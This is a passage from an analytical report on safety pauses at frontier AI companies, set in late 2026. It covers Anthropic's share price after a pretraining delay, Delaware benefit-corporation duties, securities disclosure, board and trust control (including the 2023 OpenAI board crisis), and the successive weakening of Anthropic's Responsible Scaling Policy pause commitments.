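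The recovery also began before the announcement. The shares gained 10.98% on Friday 27 November, their best day until then, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). On Monday 30 November, after Amodei published the essay, they opened roughly 7% higher, Nolan reports, and closed up 15.9%, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). On 3 December they closed at a record $121.04, 46% above the offer price.

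| Date | Closing price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Just over $97 | +17% from the offer price |
| 20 November | About $84 | −13% |
| 27 November | About $92 | +11.0% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +8.3% |

The closes for 20 and 27 November are calculated from the percentage changes. The change for 3 December comes from the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026).

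The rise on 30 November is unlikely to reflect approval of the pause, given the sums involved. Faisal puts the company's value at about $2 trillion when the shares first opened at $111.50, so the day's gain of about $14.60 a share added roughly $260 billion. The earlier high estimate of the revenue lost to a six-week delay was $7.5 billion, or about 0.5% of the company's value that Friday. Nobody could detect an effect that small, good or bad, in a share price that moved by 8% to 16% on some days.

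Other news was moving the price too. AP reports that several big AI stocks rose that Monday, recovering earlier losses. Over the weekend, industry insiders had been spreading rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Nolan notes that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought them overblown. According to AiSeek, the New York Post reported that investors expected an announcement. Xinhua reports that two cybersecurity companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, gained 10.14% and 8.31%, which would make sense if traders took the rumours seriously.

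Encryption was still in the news on 3 December, when US agencies said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Nasdaq announced the index decision only after the market closed, so the decision cannot explain that day's rise unless traders guessed it in advance.

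Investors had little reason to object to the delay itself. It was short, existing models stayed on sale, and the prospectus had already disclosed a training delay, possibly the same one. Some investors may even have taken the announcement as a hint that Anthropic's unreleased models were very powerful, and invested for that reason rather than because they valued caution.

Economists usually isolate the effect of an announcement by comparing a share's movement with what its past relationship to the market would predict. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate that relationship. The price supports only the conclusion that a six-week delay, with sales continuing, did not set off a sell-off large enough to outweigh the other news.

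A longer pause would face different market conditions. On 15 December, a first group of existing holders becomes free to sell up to about 303 million shares, Faisal reports. At the 3 December price, those shares are worth about $37 billion, some six times the expected purchases by index funds. Anthropic may extend the delay at its January review, after that date. Investor sentiment also changes quickly. On 4 December, AI-related shares fell after a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

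### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic tells buyers on the cover of its prospectus that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It also calls its governance structure "novel" and explains that the trust and the founders control it.

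Later in the document, Anthropic warns that these duties may conflict with its financial performance, and it discloses the pretraining delay of more than a month. Someone who bought shares after these warnings would struggle to argue that a later safety delay came as a surprise. But a shareholder who dislikes a long pause will quote the same document's statement that Anthropic must expand revenue rapidly to meet its computing commitments.

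Disclosing the actual delay was safer than warning only that delays might happen. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must run it for the long-term benefit of its shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court rejected a defensive measure at the advertising site Craigslist because its controlling shareholders had adopted it to protect a public-service culture rather than the company's value. But directors can choose the time horizon. In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), Delaware's Supreme Court let Time's board pursue its own long-term plan even though a bidder was offering shareholders a high price immediately. Even an ordinary company could therefore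 defend a short pause as a way to prevent theft, lawsuits or the loss of customers' trust.

Public benefit corporations, including Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business, have more freedom. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires their directors to balance the same three interests that Anthropic lists on its cover page, but sets no weights or order of priority. A board may accept lower profits for safety without showing that the pause will pay for itself later. It may also decide that a pause is not worthwhile.

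Delaware courts are reluctant to second-guess either choice. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The shareholder has to overcome that presumption. Section 365 adds a test for balancing decisions. A director satisfies it if the decision is informed, the director has no conflicting interest, and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

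For a six-week delay, the last part of the test is easy to meet. A plaintiff would do better to attack how the board reached the decision. Directors who approved a pause after a ten-minute call, with no estimate of the cost and no report from the security team, could look uninformed. A director with a stake in a rival or a computing supplier could have a conflict of interest, though under the statute, owning shares in the director's own company does not create one by itself.

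Directors also face little personal risk from an honest mistake. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt them from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict does not act disloyally or in bad faith merely by striking the wrong balance. A plaintiff who won might get a court order against the decision, but probably not money from the directors.

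### Who can sue

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, together, at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

Listing made Anthropic much easier for shareholders to sue. Before listing, they needed a 2% stake, worth about $19 billion at the May 2026 funding round's valuation of $965 billion. Now they need only 16,524 shares at the 3 December price. Many funds and some wealthy individuals can meet that threshold, and several small holders can combine their shares to reach it.

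The plaintiffs' second obstacle is that if the pause harmed the company as a whole, the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. To bypass the board, shareholders must show that at least half of the directors could not judge the claim impartially. That is difficult when trustees with no financial stake in the company elected most of the directors. Shareholders must also have owned their shares when the board decided to pause. Before suing, they can ask to inspect board minutes and papers, so what the board recorded when it made the decision may determine whether anyone sues.

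Members of the public cannot use the statute to force a pause. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

Shareholders may also sue directors for not pausing. Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the risks most central to the business. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a claim under this duty proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after a fatal listeria outbreak. Boeing's directors later settled a similar case over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. These claims are hard to win because the plaintiff must show bad faith, and courts apply the duty mainly to breaches of law and safety rules. Even so, a board would have reason to worry if it let training continue after the company's security staff warned that the model weights were exposed.

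### What courts have not decided

No Delaware court has ruled on whether a safety pause at a frontier AI company satisfies the balancing duty. The statute's wording protects a short, documented pause well, but its protection is less clear for an open-ended pause that is using up the company's cash. At some point a judge might find that no sensible person would continue the pause, but no case shows where that point is.

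Courts have also not decided how to treat mixed motives. Suppose a company's new model performs badly and its managers call the resulting delay a safety pause. The directors could not claim to have balanced the public benefit if they never considered it, but a plaintiff would need internal documents to prove that. Another open question is whether plaintiffs can avoid the minimum shareholding requirement by describing their complaint as ordinary disloyalty instead of a failure to balance.

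### What a listed company must disclose

US securities law requires a listed company to file a current report, Form 8-K, within four business days of only certain specified events, even if other events are important. A training delay is not one of them, but some events that can accompany a pause are, including the end of a major contract, the departure of the chief executive and a material cybersecurity incident. If a company pauses because someone has stolen its weights, it may therefore have to report the theft.

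Nasdaq's rules go further by requiring companies to disclose material information promptly except in unusual circumstances. Companies may also have to make a public statement when rumours are moving the share price. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may not happen, courts consider both its probability and its likely size. An open-ended hold on the company's best model would almost certainly be material, unlike a halt to one small experiment.

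The quarterly and annual reports must then describe known trends that are reasonably likely to affect results, such as idle computing capacity or a delayed product launch. Anything the company says must also be complete enough not to mislead. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over half-truths under the main anti-fraud rule, but not over pure silence. "Training continues as planned" would be a half-truth if the company had stopped its largest run.

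Regulation FD forbids a listed company from giving selected investors or analysts information before the public, unless they agree to keep it confidential. Amodei published the November announcement on a personal website. The regulator has advised since 2013 that an executive's own page is unlikely to count as public disclosure unless the company has told investors to look there. A company can remove the doubt by filing a Form 8-K at the same time.

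Buyers of a newly listed company's shares can also sue it under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement contained a material error or omission, even an innocent one. If Anthropic had settled on the delay to January before the offering and left it out of the prospectus, a buyer who paid $83 and sold at the low of $73.85 could claim at most $9.15 a share. The company would owe nothing if it proved that something else caused the fall, which would be easy because the low came before the announcement. Buyers who still held their shares on 3 December had no loss to claim.

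### What to tell investors

Warning investors about a possible pause is most useful before they invest. The company should state in its prospectus or funding agreement that it may stop training or hold back a finished model, and that this could last longer than expected and reduce revenue. It should also list the delays that have already happened. Private investors should see the same wording before they sign, because an investor who has accepted it has weaker grounds for demanding a restart later.

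On the day of the announcement, the company should tell all investors at the same time which work has stopped, which products stay on sale, and what the restart conditions and review date are. The conditions and date should match those given to staff. Giving a range for the cost is better than saying nothing, provided the company explains its assumptions. Federal law gives some protection to forecasts that carry specific warnings, but not to forecasts made in an initial public offering or ones the speaker knows to be false. During the pause, the company should correct its statements when the facts change and limit private conversations with large shareholders to information it has already published.

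After a pause, the company should publish how long it lasted, what it cost, and whether the company met its own conditions or changed them. A Delaware public benefit corporation must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, and it could include this account in that report. Investors can then use the record to judge the next pause.

The company should not promise investors or staff a restart date, because missing it could lead to lawsuits and restarting just to meet it would defeat the purpose of the pause. It also cannot promise that rivals will slow down too, that its lead will survive, or that this pause will be the last. It should be especially careful not to tell investors that pauses raise the share price, since the main evidence for that comes from a single Monday in November.

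## Deciding who can start and end a pause

Delaware law lets a board approve or refuse a pause, so the outcome depends on who sits on the board and who chose them. Whoever has the legal right to order a pause must also be able to keep it going while staff, customers and suppliers react.

At most companies, the chief executive can stop a training run with one instruction. The board can order the chief executive to stop or resume, and can dismiss one who refuses. Whoever elects the directors can replace them. These powers to overrule and replace people matter when the chief executive, the directors and those who elect them disagree. As far as the companies' announcements show, management decided on the 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

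### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, including the subsidiary that sold its products. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. A majority of the six directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

On Friday 17 November, four members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but gave no examples. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

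Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft's chief technology officer then said publicly that it would match their pay.

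Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. The tender offer went ahead a few months later.

Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to Altman's dismissal. The staff were defending their chief executive, and nobody had asked them to accept slower research. Their letter is therefore weak evidence of how they would have responded to a six-week training delay that Altman supported and explained.

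The episode does show that a board's legal power has little practical effect if the staff can leave together. Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable because it had computers, money and a licence to OpenAI's technology. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company that could barely operate. The directors had also done little to win support beforehand, and they did not explain their reasons, so employees had only Altman's side to judge.

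No one can say how much loyalty to Altman, the share sale and distrust of an unexplained decision each contributed, since all three pushed staff in the same direction. In a dispute over a pause they might conflict, and staff who feared a restart could use the same threat to resign to delay it.

### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic divides power among five classes of shares. The table combines information from the cover of its prospectus with figures from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

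| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
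| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon (14.6% of all shares) and Google (13.4%) | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats without support from the public. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and the founders' combined stake is roughly a tenth of the company. But they can sell or give away most of those shares, and Anthropic can issue new ones, without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the general vote.

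The Class F share has two weak points. A majority of the founders in the holding company must agree on how to vote it. If they cannot, Lichtenberg explains, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. If a pause divided the founders evenly, public investors could therefore gain control of the three seats. The share also lapses if the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

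After that, public shareholders would elect those directors but could not replace them all at once. The board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's share has no expiry date, so its influence would grow as the founders left.

The trust has five seats, one of them empty at the time of the final prospectus. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Zinner does not mention whether the committee can veto a choice.

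The trustees' main power is choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot order a pause themselves and can only choose directors who will.

Even the trustees' board majority can disappear temporarily. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) points out that under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei would therefore have decided a tied vote about a training run. The trustees can prevent this by filling vacancies quickly, although Zinner notes that one of the four seats needs an additional approval.

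### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. On the cover, Anthropic says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors, and does not list the matters on which employees vote or the majority they need. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, while Popular AI describes them as votes on specified protections. These descriptions are compatible with an override, but they do not establish when the founders and employees could use one.

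Delaware's general rules require directors to approve a charter change before shareholders vote on it, and they normally give a class of shares a separate vote on changes that would damage its rights. The founders' 50.1% is therefore not enough to abolish the trust's powers. An override needs special wording in either the charter or the agreement that governs the trust.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause in an earlier charter that set a threshold of 85% of general voting power, excluding the trust's own shares. AI Lab Watch was unsure whether Anthropic meant that clause or one in the trust agreement. By October 2026 the charter had no override, according to loops, and the trust agreement was still unpublished.

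For a pause, what an override can change matters as much as the majority it needs. If the founders and employees can remove a single director, they could reverse a decision quickly, but if they can only rewrite the trust's powers, they would have to restructure the company to settle an argument about one training run. A safe working assumption is that the trustees will win a serious dispute only if most of the founders, or a large part of the staff, accept the result.

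### If management wants a pause and the trust does not

Suppose that in January Amodei extends the pretraining delay by six months, and the trustees think Anthropic will lose its lead and its influence over the industry as a result. Amodei can start the extension at once. The trustees cannot order him to resume training, so they put their case to the four directors they elected.

Those directors may side with Amodei, since they owe their duties to the company and do not take instructions from the trust. The trustees can then replace them with three votes, whether the trust has four members or five. A new board majority could order the restart and dismiss Amodei if he refused. The founders would keep their three seats, but the other four directors could outvote them.

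The trustees would then need people to do the training, and some researchers would probably leave with Amodei. The founders could also try to overrule the trust with the employees' votes. A restart against the wishes of both the founders and the staff would probably fail, even if the charter allowed it.

The trustees also have little reason to attempt it, because they have no financial stake in Anthropic and would lose no money from a lost quarter of growth. They would be more likely to intervene if the pause threatened the company's survival, or if they suspected that Amodei was using safety to excuse a failing model.

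### If the trust wants a pause and management does not

Suppose the trustees believe that Anthropic's model weights are still poorly protected, and Amodei wants to start the run in January. Before the trustees could act, they would have to know about the planned run. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but Loops does not mention training runs among them. The trustees would more likely hear from the board's safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold board seats that the trust fills.

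The four directors could then order Amodei to wait. Postponing a run is easier than forcing one to start, because it requires only that nobody assign computers to the run. If Amodei accepted the decision, that would settle the matter, and few people outside the company might ever hear of it.

If Amodei refused, the directors would have to dismiss him or back down, and Anthropic would be in a position close to OpenAI's in 2023. He could stay on the board through the founders' vote. Staff could threaten to leave for any of several rivals. Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, they would also have votes, which might help the founders overrule the trust.

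Staff might support the trustees instead, since some already doubt that Anthropic's strongest models are safe to release. The trustees' chances would depend on how many employees shared those doubts and whether the directors could give them specific reasons. Telling staff that the security team had found that outsiders could copy the weights would persuade more people than a general statement about the mission.

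The final say over releases is less clear than the final say over directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's managers defer to the board on such questions. A board can still give orders, but if managers don't have to consult it before a release, it may not find out until customers do.

### OpenAI since its restructuring

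OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A public benefit corporation now runs the business, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the corporation's shares. The foundation can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. Formally, it has more power over the board than Anthropic's trust, which fills only four of seven seats.

Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures, up to halting a release. It can do so even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power to stop a product.

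But that explicit power concerns releases, and holding a release need not slow research. The agreement also doesn't guarantee that the committee will act. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether they are good enough. To hold a release, the committee therefore has to overrule a decision management has already made.

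The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a continuing role at OpenAI, which is unusual for a technology company. They supervise charities, and both obtained commitments before they let the restructuring proceed. One commitment requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. This rule is stricter than the balancing Anthropic's directors must do. It would protect a board that ordered a long pause, but a board that believes rapid progress serves the mission could still refuse one.

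The weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", the tax-law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker. Two members of the foundation's board are not directors of the company: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

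The foundation could dismiss Altman again by replacing the company's directors. It would face the same practical problem as in 2023, but with a much larger company and many more shareholders. Halting a release would be easier to defend, because staff could keep their jobs, their chief executive and most of their research.

### Companies with a controlling owner

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chair, held about 61% of its shareholder votes in 2025, though he owned a much smaller share of its stock. He could pause Meta's frontier training within a day and keep it paused for years without losing a shareholder vote. He could also end the pause the next day. The other directors can object, but he can outvote all other shareholders combined when those directors stand for election.

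Elon Musk has similar power at SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, in 2026. According to regulatory filings in the early 2020s, he held nearly 80% of SpaceX's votes and less than half of its equity. Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI the same month. A controlling owner's stated support for a pause therefore doesn't reliably predict what their company will do.

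At Google, the decision belongs to the parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, can delay an experiment, but Alphabet's managers control the budget and the products that use the models. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of its votes and can replace the board. According to The Wall Street Journal, DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure before Google ended the talks in 2021. If DeepMind wanted a pause and Alphabet opposed it, the pause would probably be short.

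| Company | Who can start a pause | Who can end it | Who can replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2023 | Chief executive or nonprofit board | Chief executive, unless the board objected | The board chose its own members |
| Anthropic | Chief executive or board | Chief executive, unless the board objects | The trust for four directors, the founders for three; trustees choose trustees |
| OpenAI now | Chief executive or board; the safety committee for releases | Chief executive, unless the board or, for releases, the committee objects | The foundation, whose board chooses its own members |
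| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Nobody without his votes |
| SpaceX | Musk | Musk | Nobody without his votes, if he still holds a majority |
| Google | DeepMind's managers for small delays, Alphabet for large ones | Alphabet's managers | Page and Brin, if they vote together |

The table omits staff because, apart from Anthropic's Class E holders, they have no special vote. Even without one, OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman in November 2023.

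### Whether insulation from shareholders protects a pause

Anthropic designed the founders' extra votes partly to protect its leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The cost of a pause appears in the next quarter's results, but its benefit may be an accident that never happens, which investors cannot see in the accounts. This gives directors who depend on shareholders' votes a reason to end the pause early, and removing that dependence lets them wait until the security work is finished.

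Investors seem willing to accept such terms. Lichtenberg, citing data compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures suggest that a company can insulate its leaders without deterring investors, but they don't show that founder control raises returns, because successful founders can demand more votes.

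The main objection to insulation is that insiders may want to race, and insulation would protect that choice too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is probably genuine but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering and that his proposals for slowing down all benefit the company. Karpf wants government regulators to set the pace, because independent monitors without legal authority tend to end up serving the industry they watch.

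Karpf wrote in September, before Anthropic announced its training delay. That delay is some evidence against him, since nobody outside Anthropic forced it. But it has been short so far and came after the share offering, so insiders risked little by pausing. It does not yet show whether they would pause if they stood to lose a lot.

The founders would bear part of that cost. At the 3 December share price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $29 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave each with nearly $6 billion. A pause that cut the share price by a tenth would then cost each of them about $600 million. Some founders may care very little about that loss but still want to race because they believe the world is safer with Anthropic in front, and giving away shares does not weaken that belief.

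The trust is supposed to correct for both motives. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers, who drafted the trust, described its members as experts in AI and ethics. Its current members are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". They may be good at noticing a dishonest process, but they would need outside advice to judge whether a model is safe to train.

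Frazier calls the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, who then chose others. This process could preserve the founders' original caution or produce trustees who seldom disagree with them.

Giving shareholders more power would not obviously help, since most of them want growth. Large index funds are a partial exception, because they hold shares across most of the economy and would lose heavily if an AI disaster damaged it. But they rarely tell a company how to develop its products. On balance, insulating leaders from shareholders makes a long pause more feasible for those who already want one, but does very little to persuade the rest.

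### Sharing out the power

A company can depend less on a few people's judgement by making a pause easier to start than to end. It could let either the chief executive or the board's safety committee stop a run for 30 days, and require both to approve the restart. A mistaken pause would then last a month at most before someone reviewed it. But a cautious committee could renew the pause indefinitely, so the full board should be able to overrule the committee with a written explanation.

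The committee's power has to cover training and internal use as well as releases. The committee also needs its own technical staff, or access to the company's security team without going through management, so that the people who want to end the pause don't decide what the committee knows.

The rules for replacing people matter most during a dispute, so before one begins, the company should fill empty board and trust seats and state who breaks a tie. It could bar the removal of safety committee members during a pause, except for misconduct. Anthropic would add certainty by stating on one page what the founders and employees can overrule, and by what vote.

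A board that may have to act against its chief executive should prepare for the week that follows. It needs a successor who has already agreed to serve, evidence it can show staff on the first day, and the support of several senior researchers. It should also know whether a partner such as Microsoft could hire the whole workforce. Of these, OpenAI's directors had only an interim replacement in 2023.

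## Commitments and contracts made before a pause

Founders and directors who favour a pause today may have left, or changed their minds, by the time their company needs one. The company can try to bind its future leaders with a public promise or a contract. Such a commitment is easy to make now, because no model yet requires a pause, but keeping it may later mean giving up billions of dollars in growth and part of the company's lead. The company will then keep the commitment only if breaking it would do more damage, for example through lost customers, resignations, legal damages or the forfeit of money already deposited with a third party.

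### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards a model would need as its abilities became more dangerous. In that version, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model would need safeguards that were not ready. It would check for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, using tests designed to give early warning. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy.

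In the 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", or a long delay between training and release. Its business partners would keep the models they already had. The financial commitment addressed the danger that a company could make a pause unaffordable years in advance by signing computing contracts that only rapid growth could pay for.

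Anthropic had removed the finances clause from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by March 2025. In version 2.1, it still promised to stop training if its security fell short and to rehearse for such a stop, but the only preparation it promised for the wider effects was to "set expectations with internal stakeholders". The changelog in the July 2026 revision goes back to 2023 but does not mention the removal. Anthropic has since taken on about $900 billion in commitments, though it still has enough cash for a pause.

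The exceptions also became much broader. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points out that from October 2024 the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

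In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It kept its existing safeguards, but moved much stronger security, which would protect models from theft by governments, to its recommendations for the industry.

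Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons in a post on the same day. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The US government was putting competitiveness ahead of safety. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that later models would need. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause.

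| Version | When Anthropic would pause | How it would prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safeguards were not ready, except in an extreme emergency | Manage its plans and finances to support a pause |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Whenever security was not ready, unless a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Rehearse, and warn internal stakeholders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Only if it had a clear lead, or its rivals had strong safeguards | No specific promise |
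| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | No specific promise |

No situation had yet forced Anthropic to pause alone, but the company wrote in February that such a situation looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew its promise to pause just as it expected keeping that promise to become expensive. Anthropic faced no fixed penalty for the withdrawal, because its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

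Nine months later Anthropic delayed pretraining, although no firm promise required it to. Managers do not need a prior commitment to take a short pause they want, but a commitment matters for a long pause they would prefer to avoid. No frontier company has yet faced such a pause.

### The criticism and Anthropic's defence

Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies, since 11 companies had adopted similar ones. But they think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company would not honour, and they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

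The criticism became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

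The signers share a distrust of Anthropic, not support for a pause, and they would not agree on a remedy. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI. Constantin (2026) also highlights Verdon's signature in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

"Quietly" fairly describes how the finances clause disappeared. It fits the February revision less well, because Anthropic published that revision with its reasons, although its post about the new version never used the word "pause". A broken promise may do a company little financial harm. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price the day after the statement. Nobody knows how they would have done without it, but it did not keep investors away.

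Anthropic's argument that a lone pause helps its rivals is strong for a long pause and weak for a short one. A company that is three months ahead would still lead after a six-week pause, but probably not after a year-long one. The argument also leaves out two benefits of pausing. Williams and Freund think a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act. Rivals who copy or steal from the leader also have less to take while the leader is paused.

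### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its general promise with three narrower ones, all of which depend on what competitors do. The new promises apply mainly to "highly capable" models. In the February version, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
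- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will match their standard, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These promises limit how much of its lead the company can lose. Under the first, it may end the pause before a rival catches up, and under the second, it is never more cautious than its competitors. Neither promise addresses idle computers or lost sales.

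Their weakness is that they leave out the situation in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. A pause would be most valuable in that situation, which resembles the market of 2026, with its leads of only a few months. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is and how safe its rivals are, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know which case applies.

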